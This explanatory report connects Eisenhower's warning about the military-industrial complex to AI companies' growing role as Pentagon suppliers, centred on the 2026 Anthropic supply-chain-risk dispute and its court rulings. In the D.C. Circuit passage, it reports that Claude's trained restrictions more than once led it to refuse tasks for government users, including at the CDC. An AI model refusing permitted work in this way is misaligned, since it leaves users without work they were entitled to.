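# Eisenhower's Military-Industrial Complex and the AI Industry's Ties to the State

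## What did Eisenhower warn about, and how have scholars judged the idea?

The military-industrial complex is a country's armed forces and the companies that supply them, viewed as a group with shared interests that influences public policy. The phrase became famous because of Dwight D. Eisenhower, a two-term US president who had commanded the Allied forces in western Europe in the Second World War. In a televised speech on January 17, 1961, three days before leaving office, he warned about the complex's influence and about a "scientific-technological elite" that might capture policy. Opponents of the Vietnam War made the first warning famous, while the second attracted much less attention. Critics now apply both warnings to AI companies, which now supply the American military.

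### The argument of the address

Eisenhower argued that the Soviet threat in the Cold War seemed likely to last indefinitely, so the country needed forces ready at any moment and could not wait for a war before it started making weapons. In the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he told viewers that the United States had had no armaments industry until the Second World War, and that civilian manufacturers had switched to making weapons when needed. This was an overstatement, because the government had long run its own arsenals and shipyards, and private gunmakers had sold to it for more than a century. By 1961 the industry was permanent, and three and a half million people worked directly in the defense establishment. The country spent more on military security each year than all its corporations earned in net income.

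Eisenhower called the need for a large military and arms industry "imperative", but he worried about their effect on politics and asked the government to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". The only check he named was "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry". He did not propose a law, a ceiling on spending, or the breakup of the complex. A military and its suppliers are bound to have some say in defense policy, and Eisenhower gave no test for when their influence becomes "unwarranted".

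He then turned to science, where he saw two dangers. Research had become expensive, and Washington paid for or directed a growing share of it, so that a government contract became "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity". He warned that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars, and also that "public policy could itself become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Statesmen had to balance these forces. Balance was the theme of the whole speech, and earlier Eisenhower had warned against the temptation to look to "some spectacular and costly action" as a cure in every crisis.

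According to *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), the first warning began with a memo that the speechwriter Ralph Williams sent his colleague Malcolm Moos on October 31, 1960, about retired officers who took jobs in a "war-based industrial complex". Moos, a former academic, liked the idea because he had been struck by the number of arms advertisements in aerospace journals. Williams later changed "war-based" to "military". The president's brother Milton added the line about the citizenry, and Moos inserted "whether sought or unsought" so that nobody would think Eisenhower was alleging a plot. The Eisenhower Library's collection holds only seven drafts, all from the last two weeks of drafting, but the Associated Press reported in 2010, after more papers were found, that there had been at least 21. The economist Winfield Riefler had used the phrase "military-industrial complex" in 1947, but he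 meant the total economic strength that each side brought to the Second World War.

Eisenhower had worried about the problem before Williams supplied the words. Harold Stassen, an aide, recalled him telling the Joint Chiefs in 1954 that the military and industry must stay "balanced and apart". Historians have therefore asked why he waited until his last week in office to tell the public, after presiding over a huge peacetime military himself. Some call him a hypocrite, while others think that advisers and Congress had constrained him, or that he distrusted his successor, John F. Kennedy. *Eisenhower for Our Time* puts more weight on spending, arguing that after 1957 political pressure had pushed him into a larger defense budget than he thought necessary, and that he expected Kennedy to resist less.

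### Whom Eisenhower meant by the elite

The obvious candidates for the elite Eisenhower warned about are the scientists he had brought into the White House himself. The historian Richard Damms made this connection in a 2000 article on James Killian, the president of MIT, and the "emergence" of Eisenhower's elite. Killian led a panel that reviewed American defenses in 1954 and 1955. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, the panel urged the National Security Council to give the intercontinental missile the highest priority. It also promoted the U-2 spy plane. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind. Within weeks Eisenhower had made Killian the first presidential science adviser and set up a science committee with direct access to the president. Rigden (2007) suggested in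 *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* that scientists may never have had a firmer hold on national policy before or since.

He probably was not thinking of them, though. Shortly before his death in 1969 he told Killian that "this bunch of scientists" was one of the few groups in Washington that seemed to be there to help the country and not themselves. The physicist Herbert York, who sat on the science committee and then ran research and engineering at the Pentagon, wrote in *Eisenhower's other warning* (1977) that the target was the "hard-sell technologists" who exploited Sputnik and the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist. According to York, they worked out what the Soviets ought to do next, assumed that a rational enemy must already be doing it, and then offered an elaborate weapon to counter it. They accused anyone who hesitated of being backward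 or of putting the budget ahead of survival.

In *President Eisenhower's Changing Search for Peace*, Jerome Wiesner, another member of the committee, linked the speech to a different dispute, over whether to pause nuclear testing. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and the physicist Edward Teller told Eisenhower that a pause would block useful inventions and that the Soviets could hide their own tests in large underground holes. Wiesner misremembered Eisenhower's phrase as the "Military-Industrial-Educational Complex", so his recollection is better evidence of the pressure Eisenhower faced than of what he meant by particular words.

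Eisenhower's own explanation best fits York's reading. When a reporter asked about the elite at a press conference the day after the speech, Eisenhower complained about magazines full of pictures of Titan and Atlas missiles. He seems to have meant experts with something to sell or a program to protect.

Sincere experts can also mislead a president. York had been a consultant to the Gaither committee, which told Eisenhower in 1957 that the country was in grave danger. In an interview in the National Security Archive, York said that the members had done their best with the information they had, that few of them knew much about Soviet programs, and that Eisenhower was right to think they had overreacted. On nuclear testing, Eisenhower escaped the influence of one group of experts by listening to another. Rigden found that by early 1958 Killian's committee had more influence with him than Strauss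 did, and it advised that a test ban would preserve an American lead. This is some evidence that a president is better protected with a rival group of experts than without one.

### How the influence might work

Eisenhower described an influence without explaining how it worked. The sociologist C. Wright Mills had already offered an explanation in *The Power Elite* (1956). He argued that the people at the top of the government, the big corporations and the military formed a single circle. In his account, they had similar backgrounds, moved between one another's institutions, and shared an interest in a permanent war economy. But Mills thought the public had become a powerless mass, while Eisenhower relied on it to keep the complex in check. Antiwar writers of the 1960s tended to misread Eisenhower as making Mills's argument.

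In *The Iron Triangle* (1981), the political scientist Gordon Adams described an exchange among three groups rather than a single circle: a government agency, the congressional committees that fund it and the companies it pays. A Pentagon office that wants a weapon needs money from Congress. Committee members want jobs in their districts and donations to their campaigns, and the manufacturer, which wants the contract, can provide both. Taxpayers bear the cost but have little reason to study any one program closely. Eisenhower left Congress out of the warning in his speech, but he described much the same relationships in his memoirs, including the towns that come to depend on a factory or a base.

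The third mechanism is economic and requires no political deal. The market for major weapons is a monopsony, meaning it has only one buyer. Dunne and Sköns (2021) describe the effects during the Cold War in *New technology and the U.S. military industrial complex*. The government cared more about performance than cost, bore most of the risk, and often paid for the research. Because ordinary competition didn't hold prices down, it wrote elaborate contracting rules instead. Knowing those rules became a skill with little use in commercial markets, and firms that had it specialized in defense. This made it hard for outsiders to enter the market and for the specialists to leave.

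Such a market rewards a tactic called the "buy in", in which a firm understates the cost or risk of a weapon to win the first contract. The military nearly always asks for changes later, when it has no other supplier to turn to, and the firm renegotiates and recovers its losses. Lockheed's C-5A transport plane became the notorious example. In 1968 A. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force official, told Congress that the plane would have a $2 billion cost overrun. He blamed low initial estimates and a repricing formula that gave Lockheed the wrong incentives. The Air Force replied that the overrun was half that. The libertarian Cato Institute has made a similar complaint about deliberate underestimates, so this criticism does not come only from the left.

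### The objections, and what defenders answer

The oldest scholarly complaint is that the complex is poorly defined. The phrase is widely known, but Salisbury's *Beyond the Iron Triangle* calls it "largely vague". Salisbury describes a triangle of the military, the government and industry, whereas Adams made Congress one of the corners. In Steven Rosen's collection *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex* (1973), Jerome Slater and Terry Nardin objected that theorists disagreed about who belonged to the complex and how it exerted influence. Rosen, however, called Mills's version "a most useful analytical construct".

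The theory is hard to test because it is vague and because the United States faced a real enemy. High military spending would be consistent with contractors having captured the government, but also with the Soviet Union being dangerous. The informative cases are those where the two explanations predict different things, and the evidence from them is mixed. The missile gap favors the critics, since there was real pressure to spend against an imaginary danger. The 1990s favor the skeptics, since military spending fell after the Soviet Union collapsed, even though the contractors had every reason to keep it up.

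Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) makes the most serious historical objection. Many people in the 1940s feared that a long contest with the Soviet Union would turn the United States into a "garrison state", with the economy and society under military direction. Friedberg argued that Americans avoided this because they distrusted central power and could resist it through their institutions, above all Congress. They held down taxes and conscription, blocked the more ambitious plans for directing industry, and left most weapons-making to private companies instead of government arsenals. On this view, the private contractors that most writing about the complex blames owe their role partly to the limits Americans placed on the state.

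Military spending has also fallen as a share of the economy since 1961, which is evidence against the idea that the complex has been running the country since then. National defense was about 9 percent of GDP in 1961 and about 3 percent in 2024, according to the federal government's historical budget tables. Harrison (2019), in *The Cold War*, a set of university lecture notes, estimated American military procurement, including research, at $200 billion in 2018, or about 1 percent of GDP, and remarked that a "medical-industrial complex" would be of comparable size. The procurement estimate leaves out soldiers' pay and the cost of operations but covers the spending that contractors compete for.

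Bill Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official for industrial policy, was blunter in a 2021 essay titled "Ike Was Wrong". He has long blamed layers of procurement rules for slowing weapons programs and keeping commercial firms out of defense. On this view, the problem is how the government buys, and more suspicion of contractors could make it worse. Dunne and Sköns's account of the market partly supports this view, since the rules are one of the barriers that protect specialist defense firms.

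Defenders of the concept have answers to most of these criticisms. A smaller share of GDP is still a great deal of money because the economy has grown so much, and the share doesn't show who decides what to buy. An industry can fail to get the total spending it wants and still secure funding for a particular aircraft. Friedberg's institutions look a lot like the check Eisenhower asked for, and heeding a warning does not make it false. The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. In a 2014 handbook chapter, Dunne and Sköns conceded that the idea lacks a consistent theoretical foundation but maintained that a complex exists and affects military spending.

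The charge is much weaker if one looks for the parts of "the complex" separately instead of asking whether the whole exists. The mechanisms above and the second warning together give five features to look for in any industry, which may have some and lack others.

1. **Firms depend on military revenue.** The measure is the share of a company's sales that comes from the armed forces. A firm that could lose its contracts and hardly notice has less reason to press for a bigger military budget.
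2. **One buyer dominates.** What matters is whether the seller has other customers for the same product, and whether the buyer has other sellers.
3. **Sellers shape what the buyer wants.** This is the hardest to establish. One has to find out who described the threat and who wrote the requirement, and a company that foresaw a need can look much like one that created it.
4. **People move between the two sides.** The *New York Times* counted 726 former senior officers at the hundred largest contractors in 1961. In 2016, by a later count, the top twenty hired 645 former senior officials, officers, members of Congress and legislative staff. Such counts establish access, and it takes further evidence to link a hire to a decision.
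5. **Policy relies on experts with a stake in it.** The stake may be money, or a program the expert has spent a career on. It matters a good deal whether the government also hears from people who know the subject and have nothing to gain.

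## How did AI companies become suppliers to the American military?

American AI research depended on military money for roughly its first thirty years. Most of the researchers worked at universities, so they resembled the scholars in Eisenhower's second warning more than the arms manufacturers in his first. By contrast, private investors paid for most of the models developed by the companies that now sell AI to the Pentagon, and the military became a customer later.

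### The military as patron

In the 1950s the Air Force built SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to large computers, which combined them into one picture of the sky that operators used to direct fighters to their targets. Estimates of the cost run from $8 billion to $12 billion in 1964 dollars, more than the Manhattan Project. The Air Force opened the first center in 1958 and finished the network in the early 1960s, but by then the Soviet Union had long-range missiles that SAGE could not stop. The network probably did more for computing than for defense. IBM, which made the computers, learned to mass-produce fast magnetic memory and applied its experience from the project to an airline reservation system.

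SAGE was not AI in the modern sense. The money for AI research came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which Eisenhower's administration had set up in 1958 in response to Sputnik. Its computing office, under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, began funding universities in 1962, hoping to give commanders better ways to work with computers. There was no single AI budget. One early grant gave MIT about $2 million for a project that included Marvin Minsky's AI group, and Stanford and Carnegie Mellon also came to rely on ARPA. The research produced time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, and a robot called Shakey that could plan its own route around a room, but little that an army could use.

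Eisenhower had feared that government contracts would replace curiosity, but Licklider's office chose people it trusted and mostly let them pick their own problems. Congress objected to that freedom and in 1969 barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct link to a military function. During the 1970s, the agency cut back AI projects in which it saw no military use.

The Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993, was much more directed. The agency, by then renamed DARPA, wanted machine intelligence and worried that a Japanese computing program would build it first. It spent about $1 billion and chose three demonstrations, one for each service: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, concludes that the program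 advanced several technologies but never combined them into the intelligent machines it had promised. DARPA shifted the money toward faster computers well before the program ended.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* recounts how, with the Cold War over, the Pentagon told its contractors in 1993 to expect far smaller budgets, while Silicon Valley's new companies found richer markets among consumers. Those companies had little commercial interest in military work, and the Iraq War and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government spying then made them distrust the government as well.

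### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. The project's software used machine learning to find and label vehicles, people and other objects in the footage, so analysts could go straight to the parts that mattered. The software did not fire weapons, but analysts could use what it found to choose targets, which is why the protesters objected.

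Google was a subcontractor, and most of its employees learned of the work only in early 2018. That April, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, just under 5 percent of the workforce, and about a dozen resigned.

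Google gave way in June, announcing that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published a set of AI principles, in which it promised not to build weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. It said it would still work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The contract was small, which must have made it easier to give up, although leaked emails showed that managers had hoped it would lead to much larger work.

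The protest may have slowed Maven, but other companies took over the work. Amazon and Microsoft took subcontracts, and Palantir, a data-analysis company that had received early money from the intelligence agencies' investment fund, became the main supplier. Its Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images and other feeds on one screen, where officers can identify targets. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the Pentagon has now deployed the system across the military and made it a "program of record", which gives it long-term funding.

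### The labs change their rules

When language models became useful to the military, most frontier AI labs (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models) had rules against military use. They dropped or narrowed those rules within about a year.

OpenAI went first, removing a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy on January 10, 2024, though it still told customers not to use its models to develop weapons or hurt people. In November, Meta made an exception to its own ban so that American defense agencies and their contractors could use its Llama models. Anthropic announced the same week that it would supply its Claude models to intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir and Amazon. In December, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, on defenses against drones. Google withdrew its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance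 in February 2025, citing international competition over AI.

The Pentagon's AI office signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI in June 2025. In July it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to the same amount. The companies were not guaranteed these sums.

Anthropic had probably gone furthest of the four into classified work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon a special government version since March 2025. The Pentagon had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks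 targets without a person deciding.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it wanted those limits removed. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract. This term lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's own restrictions forbid it.

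The law already limits what the armed forces may do, and Pentagon officials argued that a supplier that adds its own limits gains a say in military operations that nobody elected it to have. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions case by case, which would have meant calling the company for permission in the middle of an operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

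Anthropic's case was mostly about what its models could safely do. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so requiring uses to be "lawful" was a weaker safeguard than it sounded. The company gave up most of its other restrictions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions on autonomous killing and surveillance, because it could not see how the military used the government version of Claude.

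Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

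OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. It said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while accepting the Pentagon's wording on lawful use. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' military work. Hegseth issued two against Anthropic under laws that define the risk differently, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

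| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling in 2026 | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2-1, September 25 |

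### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She accepted that the Pentagon can choose its own suppliers. But she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

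Lin drew much of her evidence from the government's own behavior. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed a measure that would have treated the company as essential. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Several agencies later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Michael's memo justifying the designation listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Lin also found no technical basis for the fear of sabotage, because Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

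In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the Pentagon in court, agreed that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) took much the same view. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. These refusals, together with the argument over the overseas operation, left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had given little weight to one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control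 and Prevention, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

The majority relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas held that "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to function can be a risk, whatever the motive. Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using the old one forever. He said the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

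The two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints a passage in which Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025, and that the Pentagon had responded by giving it more work. Hegseth acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. This is good evidence about what ended the talks, but weaker evidence about why the government then did so much more than take its business elsewhere. Lin was reviewing the wider measures, including the president's ban and the order to contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the designation under the 2018 law.

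Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not address the First Amendment. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, because Congress had listed it with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that the statute did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her worry seems well founded, since every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government had conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

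On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supported the company on the statute, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in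 force.

### The companies that signed

The Pentagon could replace Claude without waiting for the courts. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements to put other companies' AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists eight: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Oracle joined later that day, after the first version of the release had listed seven companies. The agreements cover "lawful operational use". The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid depending on any one supplier, and with eight it can do without one that objects to its terms.

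In late February, as Anthropic's deadline approached, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked their employers to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic, and argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. Employees of both firms later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it alongside briefs from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. A letter from Google's staff had been enough to end the company's part in Maven in 2018, but this time both Google and OpenAI signed with the Pentagon.

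## Do AI companies and experts steer the government, or does it steer them?

In his farewell address on January 15, 2025, President Joe Biden recalled Eisenhower's and warned of a "tech-industrial complex". He was mostly concerned with the wealth of technology executives and their power over what the public reads, and he said little about weapons. Other critics, who do mean the military, speak of an AI-industrial complex in which AI companies and the state form a joint interest like the one Eisenhower described.

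Frazier (2024), in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, responded to a memorandum in which Biden told agencies to help American companies build frontier models and to adopt them quickly for national security. Only a few companies can afford to train such models, and Frazier expected fast purchasing to give those companies the unaccountable power Eisenhower had feared and to draw AI away from uses such as cancer treatment and safer cars. The anthropologist Roberto González, in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, predicted that taxpayers would pay for expensive systems that were unsafe or did not work. In *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh and Ayoub (2026) objected that industry leaders now help make the rules for buying, testing and overseeing their own products.

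These critics argue that companies shape what the military wants, that the military comes to depend on technology it doesn't own, and that the public loses control of decisions about war. Each claim could be true or false independently of the others.

### Advice from the seller

The best evidence that companies shape demand is in the labs' own contracts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Besides supplying software, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed in July 2025 to comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting frontier AI, run simulated crises with its staff, and forecast the risks of their future models. Google also agreed to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI. Google was therefore helping a customer for its AI judge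 both the threat and how much AI it needed.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest. In her view, the labs' forecasts have offered little evidence and have favored risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race. She wants independent assessors to evaluate the risks instead.

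The contracts prove that the Pentagon asked for advice, but not that it followed any. The Pentagon could also brief the labs on its missions and plans so that they would build what it wanted. On autonomous killing, it overruled Anthropic's advice about what Claude could safely do.

### Renting the technology

Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military depends too heavily on technology companies. It mostly rents its AI, so it has limited ability to oversee the models and data that guide its decisions. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, for example, although taxpayers paid for its development. They trace the problem to the end of the 1970s, when the government began giving up its own capacity to develop and maintain weapons. They want the government to rebuild some of that capacity, starting with the data systems, and to accept the cost.

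The Anthropic dispute is evidence that the state has power over a supplier it also relies on. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command kept using Claude to pick targets in Iran after the ban. In late October, Toh and Mullins thought it still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. Dependence on any single lab will probably fade, because several now make comparable models. Palantir looks harder to replace because its platform connects those models to the military's data.

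Commercial AI can also affect a decision without any lobbying. Reason recounts a CNN report that someone at Special Operations Command used a chatbot to write a report about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. The military nearly attacked the ship before discovering that the chatbot had misled the official. Human analysts make such mistakes too, as the missile gap showed, but the military will find a model's errors harder to anticipate if it can't examine the model.

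### How much money is involved?

In July 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an analysis of nine AI companies, selected because they had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. The Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for the nine in the last fiscal year. Their spending on defense lobbying grew from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees gave about 60 percent more to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy.

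The method probably exaggerates the trend. Companies that have just won contracts probably lobby more than they did ten years ago, and 2024, unlike 2022, was a presidential election year. The amounts are also small by the Pentagon's standards, since $5.8 billion is about 0.6 percent of its nearly $1 trillion budget. Toh and Ayoub calculate from procurement data that Lockheed Martin alone took in $76 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with $912 million for Anduril and $903 million for Palantir.

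However, the newcomers lobby heavily for their size. Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, and Lockheed spent $11.7 million. Per dollar of defense revenue, Palantir spent about thirty times as much as Lockheed. Some of Palantir's lobbying concerned other business, and a company entering a market has to spend money before it makes any. Still, the spending suggests that Palantir expects to gain a lot from future government decisions.

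The AI industry's biggest political spending is also separate from defense lobbying. In August 2025, AI investors and executives, including Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman, started a political fund called Leading the Future to oppose candidates who want to slow AI down. It began with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favor regulation.

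Companies differ widely in how much they depend on the government's business. The US government accounted for 73 percent of Lockheed's $71 billion in sales in 2024, according to the company's annual report. Its share of Palantir's revenue that year was about 42 percent, according to Palantir's accounts. González put the federal share at more than half, but that figure seems to include foreign governments.

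Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was small relative to its revenue. When the company signed it in July 2025, its annual sales rate was about $5 billion, so the full $200 million would have been about 4 percent of a year's revenue. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the company put its annual rate at $47 billion by May 2026, at which point the same $200 million would have been 0.4 percent. PitchBook (2026) estimated that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers. Anthropic could therefore afford to lose the Pentagon's business when it turned the Pentagon down.

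The government can still hurt an AI company by other means. After another clash between Anthropic and the administration in June, the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar government order would cost it billions in revenue.

All these figures are incomplete. Intelligence agencies keep much of their spending secret, including most details of a cloud-computing program reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. Public records also tend to list a sale under the main contractor, so sales of Claude through Palantir may appear as Palantir's revenue. Other figures overstate spending. González found that the five largest technology contracts of 2019 to 2022 had ceilings totaling at least $53 billion, but a ceiling is only the most the government may spend. Microsoft's contract for augmented-reality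 headsets had a ceiling of $22 billion, but the program had cost about $1.5 billion by 2023. The Army later transferred it to Anduril without having settled on a working design.

### Buying outside the usual rules

AI companies have been more successful at changing how the Pentagon buys than at winning a large share of its budget. They wanted it to use more Other Transaction agreements, which fall outside most standard contracting rules. NASA first used such agreements in the 1950s, and Congress let the Pentagon try them in 1989.

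Typically, the Pentagon describes a problem, and companies pitch solutions with short papers, slides or videos instead of formal bids. Officials choose one or more and negotiate the terms, including who owns the resulting technology. If the prototype works, officials can order large-scale production without holding another competition. Congress added that last step in the defense act for 2016. It matters a great deal to start-ups because many used to run out of money between a successful prototype and a regular contract. A rejected competitor has fewer ways to object, and it's unclear how far the courts can review an award.

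Spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In 2025 Hegseth made them one of two default methods for buying software, and the Pentagon used them for its deals with the four labs.

Auditors have found that the Pentagon keeps poor records of these agreements. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many it had, what they were worth, or which had moved into production. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in September 2025 that the department still lacked a good grasp of the data. Without better records, the Pentagon can hardly show that it got good value, though the gaps don't prove overcharging. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama and encouraged some use of the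 method, called it perfect for arranging sweetheart deals.

The agreements also avoid the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, which makes contractors certify their costs when there is too little competition to keep prices down. Congress has weakened that law for ordinary contracts too, by raising the threshold from $100,000 to $10 million, roughly a tenfold increase after inflation, and by exempting "commercial" products. The Pentagon has bought licenses for the Maven Smart System under that exemption. Toh and Ayoub argue that the military's version is too specialized for civilian prices to be much of a guide.

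Companies asked for these changes. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, urged senators in 2023 to get the Pentagon more comfortable with Other Transactions, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz promoted them too. But Lauren Dailey, a Pentagon procurement specialist, worked out how to use the 2016 change to attract Silicon Valley. She said the department was "not even an important minority buyer" there. The Pentagon can dictate terms for missiles because it is the only buyer, but AI companies have plenty of other customers.

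*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) supports Dailey's account. Bowne, a military lawyer, surveyed and interviewed people who make business decisions at AI companies, who considered the Pentagon an attractive customer but its contracting process a major obstacle. He recommended broader use of Other Transactions. Officials therefore had their own reasons for wanting what the industry wanted, so it is hard to say that either side captured the other.

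### The revolving door

*The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition* (Mecklin, 2026), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, maps the links from 2015 to 2025 between the two congressional armed services committees and more than 100 contractors, consultants and lobbyists. Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years* counts 21 former members of Congress and 10 former senior staff who joined military firms. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, became an executive at Palantir, and Christian Brose, who had directed the Senate committee's staff, became Anduril's chief strategy officer.

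The most troubling case is Chris Vieson, a former staff director of the House committee. He sits on a national commission that advises Congress on the future of the Navy, and is also a registered lobbyist for Saronic, which makes unmanned vessels. The commission is considering whether the Navy should use more unmanned vessels.

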